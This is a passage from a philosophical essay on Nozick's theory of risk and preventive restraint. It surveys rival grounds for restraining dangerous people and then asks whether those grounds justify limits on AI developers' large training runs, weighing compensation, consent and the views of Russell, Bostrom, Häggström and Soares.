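Gun laws also apply to many people at once, and the total danger may be large even if each person's share is tiny. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Rabinowitz (1978) argues that the treatment of risky acts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* fails on this point. On his reading, Nozick assumes that people may use force against a risky act only if that act is serious enough on its own, whatever others are independently doing, and that every right to use force is one that a single person could exercise without a state. Rabinowitz finds no good argument in the book for either assumption.

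He poses a puzzle about a man who owns several factories. Their combined risk frightens the people living nearby so badly that they are entitled to make him reduce it or close down. The man responds by selling each factory to a different buyer. The total danger is unchanged, but no factory is dangerous enough on its own to prohibit, so the sale leaves the residents unable to stop the danger. They can still claim compensation for any actual damage.

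Nozick might reply that people could solve the problem by agreement. Rabinowitz answers that some would refuse, because they could enjoy the safety produced by everyone else's restraint without restraining themselves. He prefers public rules, made by fair political procedures, that keep each person's total risk below a set level. The rules would also compensate people injured by risky acts and people disadvantaged by bans. Among rules that do all this, society would choose those that produce the most overall welfare.

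Rabinowitz reads the further-decision test as deference to individual responsibility and says little else about it, but his complaint can be extended to it. Of a hundred thousand people who buy pistols this year, perhaps none has decided to shoot anyone, yet it may be almost certain that a few will. If we apply the test to each buyer separately, we will find no purchase to prohibit.

A defender of the test can answer that each factory adds to the danger without anyone making a further choice, so its owner is already imposing part of the risk. A careful pistol owner adds nothing to the shootings that other owners commit, and a ban restrains him only because nobody can tell him apart from the people who will choose to shoot. This seems a good reply, but it doesn't solve the problem of the factories.

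The principle of fairness, which says that people who benefit from others' cooperation must do their share, may offer another way to justify some gun laws. Nozick rejects the principle and compares enforcing it to throwing books into people's houses and then demanding payment (p. 95). Rabinowitz suggests limiting it to rules that make everyone's rights more secure and leave each person better off than he would be without them. He thinks this version could support some curfews and some gun laws. If everyone else in a town gives up their pistols and the town is safer as a result, a man who keeps his own is taking advantage of his neighbours, whether or not he would ever fire it.

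This argument does not depend on a prediction about the man, so the objection that he has not yet decided to do wrong does not apply to it. It could not easily support preventive detention, because a person locked up for other people's safety is unlikely to be better off under the rule that put him there.

### Aggression in place of risk

Rabinowitz wants society to have more power over risk, but Warren thinks Nozick has already given it too much. He takes up a 1977 complaint by Murray Rothbard, an economist who believed that no state is legitimate. Rothbard argued that if people may use force against others whose activities are risky and frightening, there is almost no limit to what they may forbid. Warren adds that Nozick's dominant agency may ban even procedures whose reliability is unknown, so ignorance of a risk can also justify force. He thinks such exceptions eventually turn rights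 into one more factor to consider when weighing harms against benefits.

Rabinowitz also finds the permission too wide in one respect. As he reads the principle of compensation, a single person could prohibit any act that exposed him to a frightening risk of death, as long as he compensated the people he stopped for the resulting disadvantages. He thinks everyone would find this untenable.

Warren would replace most talk of risk with the ordinary idea of an aggressive act. We can reasonably judge that an armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun a boundary crossing, so the householder may use force. Known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a crossing more likely, and nobody may use force against them for that. Warren does not want to define aggression by any threshold of probability.

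The further-decision test already protects the robbers eating pizza from preventive restraint. Unless they are meeting to plan a robbery, any robbery would depend on a decision they have not made. Warren does not consider the test, but it provides much of the limit that he and Rothbard find missing, at least where the danger comes from what people may later choose to do.

The test also deals more easily with some cases that trouble Warren. He concedes that a rule against aggressive acts would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. A drunk driver attacks nobody, but he may kill someone without making any further decision to do wrong, so the test does not protect him from restraint. His case still raises the part of Warren's objection that the test cannot resolve. When no further decision stands between an act and the harm, whether restraint is justified depends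 on how much risk is too much, and Nozick admitted that he had no principled way to draw that line.

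## What else could justify restraint before any harm?

Other philosophers and lawyers have proposed grounds for early restraint that do not depend on Nozick's further-decision test. Some would let the public step in less often than he would, and others much more often. They disagree mainly about what must happen before anyone may interfere.

### An overt act of aggression

Murray Rothbard, whose complaint about risk Warren took up, gives the strictest answer. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, which Mises Daily reprinted from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he says nobody may coerce a person who is not "directly engaged in an overt act of aggression". Elsewhere in the book he adds that a threat counts as such an act only if it is palpable, immediate and direct. On this view, a householder may use force on an armed burglar who is breaking down the door, but not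 on a neighbour he merely fears.

Rothbard defends this rule by asking where prevention would stop without it. If a group's crime rate is a reason to restrain its members, he asks, why not lock up every black teenage boy in America until he is older, and compensate him with good food, playgrounds and lessons in a trade? Why not ban alcohol and hand out free grape juice, since people commit more crimes and drive worse when drunk? He means both as absurdities, and he thinks Nozick's resort offers no real protection against them. The first example is less of a problem for Nozick than Rothbard supposes, because the further-decision test forbids confining people for crimes they have not chosen to commit. But the test does not protect a drunk driver, so the alcohol example is harder for Nozick to answer.

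The rule works well for limiting officials who want wide powers, because a court can usually find out whether a man was breaking down a door without predicting what he will do next year. Rothbard also doubts that anyone can measure most risks. He thinks we can measure a risk only where events are random, alike and repeated many times, as with a lottery or a roulette wheel, and human conduct is rarely like that.

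But many dangerous people never attack anyone. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised the libertarian ban on aggression as all-or-nothing about risk, because it gives no way to tell how much risk counts as aggression. Nozick had the same problem in deciding how much risk counts as a boundary crossing.

Some libertarians reply that pointing a gun at someone is aggression because it threatens him, whereas exposing him to a possible accident is not. They say that people who dislike the risks of the road can stay off it, and people who fear falling aircraft can move house. This distinguishes the two cases, but it puts the whole burden of a danger on the people exposed to it. Suppose a landowner builds a reservoir above a village, and engineers expect its wall to fail in the next wet winter. On this view he threatens nobody, so the villagers must leave their homes or wait for the flood,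 and it is hard to see why they should be the ones to move.

### Risk as a wrong in itself

The villagers have a better claim if the landowner wrongs them by exposing them to the flood, whether or not the wall breaks. Nozick came close to this view when he suggested that imposing a risk on people who know of it and fear it is plausibly a boundary crossing. A broader version of the view does not require fear. Suppose a soldier loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, points it at a sleeping comrade and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the comrade never finds out. He is no worse off, but most of us would say that the soldier had no right to risk the comrade's life.

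If imposing a risk is a wrong, then the landowner has been wronging the village since he filled the reservoir, and restraining him before any harm occurs stops a wrong already under way. This also explains why the villagers may demand repairs now instead of settling for a promise of damages later.

Not every risk can be a wrong, so imposing a risk is presumably wrong only if the risk is substantial and the person imposing it has neither the consent of those exposed nor a good enough reason. Ordinary driving is permissible because the risk is small and most people impose about as much of it as they bear. The reservoir is a wrong because only the people downhill bear the danger, and that danger is large.

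Rothbard rejects this approach. He borrows the term "proper assumption of risk" from another libertarian, Williamson Evers, and holds that each person bears the risks to his own body and property. He may insure himself against them, but if he forces other people to reduce them, he becomes the aggressor. This is sensible for a risk like lightning, but less convincing when my neighbour stacks fireworks against my barn, because he created the danger and could end it by moving them.

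It is also unclear what the exposed person has suffered. Suppose the soldier's revolver had a broken firing pin and could not have fired. His comrade was then never in danger, though nobody knew it. One can answer that we should judge a risk by the evidence available when a person acts, and on that evidence the soldier was gambling with a life. But this seems to locate the wrong more in the soldier's attitude than in anything that happened to his comrade. That may not matter much for prevention, because a bystander who grabs the revolver has no better evidence than the soldier, and nobody would blame him for acting on it.

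On this ground, imposing a large, unjustified risk on people wrongs them. But the ground does not by itself supply the cutoff that Nozick looked for, so we still have to decide which risks are large and unjustified.

### Steps already taken toward a wrong

The law has traditionally dealt with dangerous people by punishing responsible people for crimes and committing some mentally ill people to hospital. Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, points out that this lets the state do little about a sane person who is dangerous but has not yet committed a crime. Legislatures have tried to fill this gap by criminalising ever earlier stages of preparation, although people at those stages deserve little or no punishment. Ferzan would instead fill it with an idea from the ethics of self-defence.

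She sets out the idea again in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014), using two cases. In one, a man points a gun at you and says he is going to kill you. In the other, adapted from Nozick, you are at the bottom of a well and your enemy pushes an innocent man down on top of you. His fall will kill you unless you destroy him first with a ray gun. Perhaps you may defend yourself in both cases, but only the gunman has lost his right to complain through his own conduct. He cannot object that he might have missed or changed his mind, because he chose to present himself as a threat and so allowed you to act on your prediction. Ferzan calls this limited loss of rights "liability".

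She thinks the state may rely on liability at an earlier stage than a person defending himself usually could. The person being restrained must intend harm, or be willing to risk it without justification, and must have acted to further that aim. Some official body must establish both facts, and that he still plans to go through with it. An agency may then supervise him in ways meant to prevent that particular crime. It must review the supervision at set times and end it once someone shows that he has given up the plan.

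Ferzan illustrates the range of possible measures with the control orders that Britain introduced in 2005 for terrorist suspects. The government could restrict where a suspect worked, whom he met and when he left home, and could monitor him electronically. She does not recommend copying the orders, which required only reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone was involved in terrorism.

Ferzan's account deals well with the man who goes to rent a lorry for an attack. Nozick's weakest principle lets the police stop him at the rental desk, but Nozick gives little guidance on what they may do with him after that. Ferzan would let the state keep him away from rental firms and require him to report regularly for as long as he holds to his plan. She can also explain why he has no complaint about this, although a man who shares his opinions but has planned nothing would.

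The criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth fears that governments use civil orders of this kind to get around the presumption of innocence. The orders can impose severe restrictions without the protections of a criminal trial. Ferzan replies that the phrase "presumption of innocence" has several meanings, from which she draws two claims. The first is that civil restraint should come with the same procedural protections as criminal punishment. The second is that certain questions should be decided first, and perhaps only, in a criminal trial. She rejects the second claim but tentatively accepts that her civil system should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard answers much of Ashworth's worry, but it would also make orders hard to obtain at the earliest stages, when there is least evidence of what anyone intends.

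The comparison with self-defence is weaker. The gunman's victim has a second or two to act, while the police may have months to watch a suspect, talk to him or warn him off. Ferzan accepts that the state's extra time and resources may change which measures it can use, but she thinks the aggressor has still forfeited his right to complain.

That is easy to accept when a man is already driving toward the crowd. If he has only looked up the price of renting a lorry, he may well never carry out an attack, and it is much less clear that he has presented himself as a threat to anyone.

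In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan complain that the criminal law now punishes people who have yet to perform a culpable act, and they would restrict such people's liberty instead. A critic can ask how someone forfeits his freedom of movement without having done anything culpable enough to punish. The best answer is probably that he forfeits very little at first, and a requirement to stay away from one building needs less justification than a year under guard.

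### Wrongs that other people will choose

Ferzan's account, like Nozick's test, mostly concerns what a person will do himself. Lawyers call a harm remote when an act leads to it only through a later choice, often somebody else's. For example, a burglar may use a key that a locksmith copied, or a poisoner may follow a method that a chemist published.

Nozick's gang leader shares responsibility for the beating his follower chose to carry out, but he wanted it and ordered it. A locksmith also joins in a crime if he copies a key for a customer who says he plans to rob the house, even if he would rather the man didn't. It seems fair to hold both responsible for what follows. A locksmith who cuts a hundred keys a week, and knows only that some of his customers must be burglars, has not joined in any crime. If he were responsible for every use of his keys, nobody could safely sell kitchen knives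 or teach chemistry, and each person's liberty would depend on how his worst neighbours behaved.

The later actor's choice also does less to excuse the earlier actor when the later actor is not fully responsible. A father who leaves a loaded pistol on the kitchen table cannot excuse himself by saying that his six-year-old decided to pick it up.

The hard cases are those in which the person who acts first intends no harm but the later harm could be enormous. A firm that sells samples of a deadly virus to anyone who pays may sincerely hope that all its customers are researchers, but having only sold the virus would be a poor defence after an epidemic. The law can require the firm to check who its customers are, which is a small burden, without treating it as an accomplice. A firm that skips the checks then does something wrong of its own. This works less well where no check would help, for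 instance because the seller cannot control who eventually gets the goods. Lawmakers must then either ban a sale by someone with no bad intention or accept the danger.

### Immunity lost through earlier crimes

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, starts from the premise that the state owes all autonomous adults a presumption that they will obey the law. It must leave them at liberty and hold them to account if they break the law. Locking them up because they are predicted to offend would treat them like dangerous animals. Walen argues that people can lose the benefit of this presumption by committing a very serious crime or a string of serious ones.

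The loss is part of the punishment. Suppose a court sentences a man to fifteen years in prison for his third rape and also removes his immunity to long-term preventive detention for a period of twenty-five years, starting at the same time. After the fifteen years, the state may hold him for up to ten more if he is still dangerous. It could not do this to a man with no convictions, however dangerous he was predicted to be.

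Nozick treats past crimes as evidence of what a person may do, whereas Walen thinks they change what the state owes him. Walen can therefore justify holding a prisoner who is clearly still violent when his sentence ends but has taken no step toward a new crime. Ferzan's account does not cover him, and the further-decision test forbids holding him.

Two men may commit the same crimes, yet one goes home after fifteen years while the authorities hold the other for twenty-five because they judge him more dangerous. An obvious objection is that the extra ten years are simply a longer sentence. Walen can answer that both men received the same punishment, since both lost their immunity for the same period, and that the state uses the forecast only to decide whether to exercise the power it has gained. Walen also argues that a retributive theory, which ties punishment to what offenders deserve, can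 make room for preventing future harm, and that proportionality could limit how much immunity an offender loses for a crime.

That is a real answer if the lost immunity is a punishment the man deserves. But he will still experience the last ten years as prison, and he will serve them because of something he has not done. The loss of immunity also has to be short enough to fit the crime. Otherwise the state could impose it for life for every burglary and detain any burglar it liked.

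### People who cannot govern their own conduct

Most legal systems confine some people who have committed no crime, on the ground that mental illness makes them dangerous. The English jurist William Blackstone gave the traditional reason in the eighteenth century, writing that "madmen" should not have the liberty of acting because they are not answerable for their actions (quoted in Dershowitz 2009, *The Preventative State*). This reason resembles Nozick's exception for people viewed as mechanisms, but it rests on a medical condition rather than a metaphor.

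Morse, in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, argues that the state should detain people only for desert or disease, meaning that they deserve it for a crime or that a disorder leaves them without responsible control of their dangerous conduct. He grants that a system of detention justified purely by its results would be coherent, but he considers it politically and practically unacceptable.

A case from 1835 shows both the appeal and the danger of the disease ground. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* (2025), Mark Pulliam's review of a recent book by Dershowitz, retells it. Richard Lawrence tried to shoot President Andrew Jackson, but both his pistols misfired. A felony then required actual harm, so the prosecutor, Francis Scott Key, could charge him only with a misdemeanour. The jury took five minutes to find Lawrence insane, and he stayed confined until his death in 1861. If he was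 as ill as the jury thought, it would have been absurd to release him after a short sentence. But Key had not actively opposed the insanity defence, because he saw that Lawrence would probably be locked up far longer if found insane than if convicted.

Governments have the same motive today. Ferzan argues that in deciding when states may confine sexual predators as mentally disordered, the United States Supreme Court failed to find a principled difference between them and ordinary criminals. If a strong desire to commit crimes counts as a disease, disease could justify detaining nearly everyone the public would like to detain. Morse insists on genuine disease to prevent this, but judges would then have to resist public pressure in the cases where the public is most afraid.

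The opposite complaint is that Morse protects too many people from restraint. Under his limits, a sane man who has served his sentence must go free even if he is still dangerous, and sooner or later such a man will hurt somebody. Morse accepts that his limits make the public less safe, but he thinks liberty is worth the risk. Anyone who shares Nozick's view of preventive restraint has to accept a similar risk.

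### Quarantine

Most of us think the state may isolate people with dangerous infections, even when they are sane and have committed no crime. If so, perhaps it may also isolate people who are dangerous in other ways. Schoeman (1981) examined this argument in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*. The authorities would need a valid standard for judging how great a threat someone posed, and they would have to reassess each detainee often and release him when the threat had passed. The process would be civil, so he would avoid the stigma of a criminal conviction. Schoeman did not advocate the practice, given the legal and practical obstacles, but he thought that quarantine and civil detention raise the same issues about how we treat autonomous people.

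The usual response is that quarantine is different. Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, looks for a respect in which detention is always worse and does not find one. (He uses "preventive detention" for holding offenders beyond any punishment they deserve, so his detainees have at least committed crimes. He sets aside the possibility that they have thereby lost some rights.)

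Several differences between preventive detention and quarantine hold only some of the time. Detaining a dangerous criminal may protect the public less than isolating a carrier does. But some quarantines cover everybody in an affected district, including people who have met no one infected, and releasing an unreformed terrorist could lead to many deaths. Being labeled "high risk" may push an offender toward crime, but a healthy person quarantined among the sick may catch the disease. Detention carries a stigma, but so does HIV. Desert doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because neither detainees nor people in quarantine deserve their confinement. Public health officials may be worse placed than judges to assess what anyone deserves, but they can safely assume that hardly anyone deserves quarantine.

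Douglas takes more seriously the argument that detention fails to respect people. According to this argument, a person has to choose to commit a crime, whereas a virus spreads regardless of what its carrier decides. Detaining someone because of a predicted crime therefore treats him as one of the "beasts in a circus", a phrase Douglas quotes from the criminologist Andrew von Hirsch. This argument is close to the idea behind Nozick's test.

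Douglas tries several ways of stating what respect forbids. It cannot forbid every measure that would work equally well on animals, because motorway barriers would do so and are not disrespectful. Detention need not express the belief that someone is incapable of reasoning, since the state can offer him talking therapy at the same time. Another possibility is that respect forbids acting on a prediction that a person will choose wrongly. A tax authority would do this if it watched the very rich more closely because they evaded tax more than other people, and Douglas sees no disrespect in that. He allows that a prediction may be unfair if it relies on traits such as age or sex, for which nobody is responsible. A prediction based on someone's past conduct or declared plans is not unfair in that way.

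One might distinguish detention from a tax inspection by how much more harm it does, but Douglas replies that if disrespect lies in the judgment behind an act, it is unclear why the act's severity should matter. This is the weakest point in his case, because respect may also concern what we leave people free to do. A rich man under inspection can still decide to pay his taxes and will get credit for it, whereas a man in a cell cannot show that he would have kept the law. The motorway barrier, like the inspection, leaves drivers free to go nearly anywhere except into oncoming traffic.

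Even so, this objection applies to some quarantines. Douglas notes that some infections spread only if the carrier makes certain choices, such as having unprotected sex or ignoring advice to stay at home. If the state forcibly isolates a carrier who would have stayed at home willingly, it denies him the chance to choose well, just as it does with the man in the cell. Anyone who approves of isolating him already accepts some restraint based on predicted choices. Someone who rejects it can use the analogy to justify detaining only people whose danger does not depend on their choices, and Nozick allowed that.

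People who accept the analogy between detention and quarantine should also accept the duties that come with quarantine. Douglas observes that quarantine should be as mild as possible and include treatment. He adds that some writers, including Schoeman, think the people confined should be compensated. He suggests that similar measures might be justified for detainees, and Nozick would agree about the compensation.

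### A body of law for prevention

Nozick referred his readers to earlier work by Alan Dershowitz, who has argued for decades that the law neglects prevention. Dershowitz's 2009 essay explains why he thinks the problem has become urgent. Punishing people after the event works as a deterrent only if society can absorb the first harm and the offender fears the punishment. With a suicide attacker who can kill thousands, both conditions may fail. Governments therefore act in advance, by means ranging from surveillance and detention to war, and Dershowitz writes that they do so "without a firm basis in law, jurisprudence, or morality".

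He contrasts this with the law of punishment, whose rules developed over centuries and include a maxim about error, that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Prevention has no agreed counterpart. He lists some factors to consider before acting early, including the nature of the feared harm, the downsides of both successful and failed intervention, and whether either the harm or the intervention can be undone.

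*Incapacitation of the Dangerous* gives a different reason for a separate system. American criminal justice already practises preventive detention but disguises it as punishment, which the paper argues is unfair to defendants and weakens the moral credibility that criminal justice needs to control crime. Under an open civil system, the state would at least have to admit that it was detaining people for what they might do.

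Dershowitz's *The Preventive State* (2025) proposes a general framework. Federman's review, also called *The Preventive State*, quotes Dershowitz's remark that "no systematic jurisprudence" of prevention has ever existed. According to Law & Liberty, his central proposal is a sliding scale of proof. The state would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt to confine someone for a year or more. Probable cause or a bare balance of the evidence would be enough for one to ten days, and intermediate standards would apply to the periods between. Anyone facing ninety days or more would have a lawyer, the right to cross-examine witnesses and a careful appeal.

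The scale fits the common view that a night in custody needs less justification than a year. Ferzan's civil orders and Walen's extended detention could use something like it. The scale also gives officials a reason to choose the shortest confinement that will work.

Pulliam thinks Dershowitz's proposal is unworkable because a contested hearing with an appeal might take months or years, by which time the attack would have happened. Dershowitz's scale partly answers this, since a court could approve ten days of confinement on weaker evidence while the parties prepared for a longer hearing, but ten days will not cover months of litigation. Pulliam also doubts that one framework can cover measures as different as censorship, compulsory vaccination and the removal of someone's guns. This objection is harder to answer, because the scale applies only to confinement. For the other measures, Dershowitz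 offers only a balance between mistakenly acting when there was no danger and failing to act when there was. Federman worries that judges who strike this balance from experience will reach different results.

A rule about proof also doesn't settle what the state has to prove. A court could require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a man is dangerous, that he has begun to carry out a plan, or that he is ill, and each requirement would let the state detain different people. Dershowitz's law of prevention would therefore still need one or more of the grounds below.

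| Ground for restraint | What must already have happened | Can it reach someone who has done no wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Overt aggression | The person has begun an attack or made an immediate threat | No |
| Risk as a wrong | The person has exposed others to a substantial, unjustified risk | No |
| Steps toward a wrong | The person has formed a culpable aim and acted on it | No |
| Another person's later wrong | The person has encouraged or knowingly helped it, or neglected a duty of care | No |
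| Lost immunity | A court has convicted the person of a very serious crime or several serious ones | No, but he need not have begun a new one |
| Lack of responsible agency | The person has lost responsible control of dangerous conduct | Yes |
| Quarantine | The person has become a danger to others, perhaps through no act of his own | Yes |

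## Is an AI developer like a dangerous person?

A dangerous person is different from a person doing something dangerous. A man with three convictions for assault is dangerous, but he is doing nothing dangerous while he is asleep in bed. A harmless engineer who has never hit anyone is doing something dangerous when laying demolition charges beside a crowded school.

Nozick's objection to preventive restraint applies to the sleeping man, who has not decided to hurt anyone, but not to the engineer. She has already decided to bring the building down, and the danger comes from the blast, so her neighbours can stop her without predicting anything about her character.

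A ban on training runs above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, is like a rule about explosives in that it restricts an activity however honest the company's managers are. But a law that restricts an activity can still rest on a prediction about choices, as gun laws do, since most guns hurt nobody unless the owner decides to fire. If the only danger of a training run were that the company might later release the model recklessly, a ban would restrain the company for a choice it had not made. If the run could do harm even while everyone at the company behaved well, the ban would be closer to the rule about explosives. The answer depends on how training works, so the wording of the law can't settle it.

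Developers also have legitimate aims. A company's founders may want to cure diseases, get rich or both, and neither aim makes a training run preparation for a planned wrong. Ferzan's ground for restraint requires a culpable aim, so it would not normally apply to them either. But if the run itself is dangerous, good aims don't protect a developer from restraint any more than they protect the engineer.

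### What a limit takes away, and from whom

Preventive detention takes away a man's job, home and free time as well as any chance to commit a crime. A ban on training models above a certain size is narrower, because the company can still sell its existing models and train smaller ones, and its staff remain free.

The staff do lose something, though. A researcher may have spent fifteen years learning to build very capable models, and a ban would end the one kind of project he cares about. If rights protect a person's ability to shape his own life, as Nozick suggested, ending his life's work is more serious than costing a shareholder money. But the researcher could still study existing models, publish and teach. Virologists work under a similar limit, since they may not grow smallpox in a private laboratory, however much they would learn from it.

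A light burden does not by itself make a ban permissible in Nozick's theory, because the result of the further-decision test does not depend on the burden. If a training ban passes the test, the burden on the company affects how much compensation the public owes it.

Detention also singles someone out, because officials study his past and conclude that he is more likely than other people to do wrong. A compute threshold requires no such finding and stops careful and careless companies alike. Officials would find it hard to use against a company they disliked without also stopping its rivals. This protection is imperfect, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs and a legislature could choose a threshold that caught just one of them. A licensing system that favoured developers whom officials trusted would bring back judgments about character. Applying a restraint to everyone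 also does not by itself justify it. A curfew on every adult in a town would still confine people who have not decided to do anything wrong.

A company is also not a person. It has no life to shape, feels no fear and cannot be jailed. These differences do not show that it has no claims, because restraining a company restrains the people in it. Nozick holds that a protective association's legitimate powers are only the sum of the rights that individuals transfer to it (p. 89). If the same is true of companies, ten programmers who may each train a model alone may also do it together, but forming a company cannot entitle them to expose strangers to a danger that none of them may impose alone.

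Nozick would also restrict limited liability. Shareholders today usually lose no more than they invested. In his minimal state, customers, creditors and workers could accept such a limit by contract, but a company's liability to outsiders would be unlimited, and he expects that it would buy insurance (pp. 133–134). If a developer with $1 trillion in assets caused $5 trillion of damage to people who had never dealt with it, its owners would presumably owe the other $4 trillion, so they might examine the risks of a training run more carefully before funding it.

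### The roulette player and the manufacturer

Two of Nozick's examples are closer to an AI developer than the man just out of prison is. In one, someone wants to play Russian roulette on Nozick, who stops him in self-defence. In the other, a manufacturer wants to use a very risky process that is efficient and, if things go well, harmless. Nozick thinks the people living near the factory "surely" don't have to compensate the manufacturer for the money he loses when they stop him (p. 79), and that the roulette player isn't owed compensation either.

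The residents object to what the manufacturer is doing now, so they need not show that he is wicked or that he will later decide to do wrong. He resembles an AI developer more than the roulette player does, because he is making something useful and would be glad if nobody got hurt. But the example assumes that his process is very risky, which is the main point of dispute about training runs. The danger is also limited to a few streets around a factory, whereas a training run that endangered anyone might endanger people on every continent, including many who had never heard of the company and many who badly wanted its product.

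On this reasoning, the public would usually owe a developer nothing for barring its most profitable project. Nozick requires compensation only for a disadvantage compared with the normal situation, and a manufacturer with other profitable options suffers none, even if everyone else may pursue their best option because it happens to be safe (p. 83). If a ban on an enormous new model left a developer earning $8 billion a year from its existing models instead of an expected $20 billion, the public would owe it none of the $12 billion difference. But Nozick would perhaps compensate someone who could earn a living only by a dangerous process, and even someone whose only possible enjoyment was playing Russian roulette on another person with a gun of 100,000 chambers (p. 82). An engineer whose skills had no other use would therefore have a better claim than a large company. The public might also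 owe compensation if the ban were so broad that it stopped people from doing ordinary things, such as running programs on rented computers.

A developer might object that it is only writing software, which thousands of firms do. Nozick saw that almost any act is normal under some description. Playing Russian roulette on someone is a more dangerous way of having fun, and the risky process is a more dangerous way of earning a living (p. 82). He tries to avoid this problem by asking how badly off the ban leaves the person instead of how to classify the act. That works tolerably well for a rich company, which remains better off than nearly everyone after the ban.

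Benefits to other people are a better argument for developers. Nozick remarks that people might decide to allow mining or trains because they are valuable, though they can be as risky to a passer-by as compulsory Russian roulette with enough chambers, which is not valuable (p. 74). Similarly, he thinks a society should presumably permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs. The fairest arrangement, where feasible, is for those who benefit to compensate those who suffer. For example, airlines, and through them their passengers, might pay to soundproof houses near an airport and then compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value (pp. 79–80).

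A developer whose models might speed up the search for new medicines therefore has a claim that the roulette player lacks. It could also compensate people for small harms, as the airlines do. But it cannot compensate people its model has killed, and if everyone is dead, none of their relatives or favourite charities will be left to receive the money.

### Roulette or surgery

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked on AI for more than forty years, has applied the roulette comparison to AI companies. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP, at a summit in New Delhi, that governments were allowing companies to play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this a dereliction of duty. Because he is criticizing governments, his complaint is more about what the public should forbid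 than about how much blame the companies deserve.

The comparison with Russian roulette is accurate about the people at risk, who have not agreed to the gamble, cannot get out of the way, and will not recover if it goes badly. It is less accurate about the gamble itself. Anyone can work out the odds with a six-chambered revolver, whereas experts disagree widely about the danger from AI. A developer can also test a model partway through training and stop, while a roulette player learns nothing until he pulls the trigger. Finally, the people at risk may benefit from AI, but they gain nothing from surviving someone else's game of roulette.

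According to Bove, Russell also believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. That makes them sound a little like people Nozick would view as mechanisms already in operation. The likeness is weak, since an executive who would lose his job by refusing can still refuse. If Russell is right, though, a limit binding all the companies at once would give the executives what they want, and they could hardly complain about it. But the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, reads Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as insisting that pushing ahead is the only way to go.

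In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the roulette comparison, which he attributes to Russell among others. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon. All of us will die of age or illness if nothing else kills us first, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might find treatments that prevent this.

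Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent. The model counts only the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and Häggström objects that many of us care about them.

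A more basic problem with the surgery comparison is that the patient accepts a risk to himself for his own benefit. Suppose success would leave everyone with 60 years left to live. A man who otherwise expected to live another 10 would gain expected years at any risk below 83 per cent, while a young woman who expected another 58 would lose them at any risk above about 3 per cent. Averaging their prospects treats them as one patient, but Nozick based his theory of rights on the claim that people are separate individuals. With the figure of 1,400 years, nearly everyone would gain even at a fairly high risk, so the conflict would be much smaller. But that figure depends on treatments that nobody has yet invented, and some people would still prefer to keep the years they have.

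Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who is annoyed at waiting for a lifting bridge. He asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines. The comparison with AI leaves out benefits much larger than five minutes saved, such as the cures that Bostrom hopes for. The driver also asks his passenger before taking the risk, whereas AI developers don't ask the people their work might kill.

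Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority. Nozick could not accept this, because he denies that anyone's right to act depends on the agreement of 51 or 85 per cent of other people (p. 89). A majority could not consent on behalf of the rest, any more than two passengers could consent for the third. Nozick does allow some boundary crossings without consent, but only if they cause no general fear and the actor pays compensation. A gamble with everyone's life would presumably meet neither condition.

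A defender of Bostrom can say that Bostrom is working out what people stand to gain and lose, and that who should decide is a separate question. A surgeon's survival figures are useful in the same way, but they do not entitle her to operate on someone without consent.

### Is uncovered risk a kind of theft?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that even a strict libertarian should object to what AI companies are doing. A gambler who keeps his winnings and leaves strangers to cover his losses is in effect stealing from them. People who take risks with others' lives or property should therefore be able to pay for the damage, if necessary through insurance. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a one per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what it owns. None could pay for the damage alone, but they can pool their money to cover the unlucky one.

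Insurance of this kind does not work when everyone might die. An insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares concludes that developers should pay each person they endanger enough in advance to make up for the risk, and should stop if they cannot. If a training run had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, and each of eight billion people would accept that risk for $5,000, the developer would owe $40 trillion before starting. Soares defends the principle but does not work out a payment scheme. In practice, he wants states to enforce a shutdown.

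Soares's proposal resembles Nozick's third way of treating a risky act, in which the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. But Nozick was less sure about people who cannot pay. He thought a society that prohibited every uninsured risk would hardly be free, but he also asked why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom (p. 78). A libertarian can therefore hesitate over Soares's conclusion without being inconsistent.

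A trustee who bets a client's savings at a casino, wins, and returns the money before the client notices has still done wrong. So the comparison between theft and a training run does not seem to fail just because a run that goes well takes nothing from anyone.

The comparison fails over payment. A thief who leaves a fair price has still stolen, so if exposing people to the risk is like theft, paying them without their agreement would not make it acceptable. If each person may set his own price, anyone who refuses every sum can stop the project, and some people would refuse, especially the rich. If officials set the price instead, they will expose some people to danger for money those people would have turned down. They will also have to choose an estimate of the danger, which gives them considerable power over the companies.

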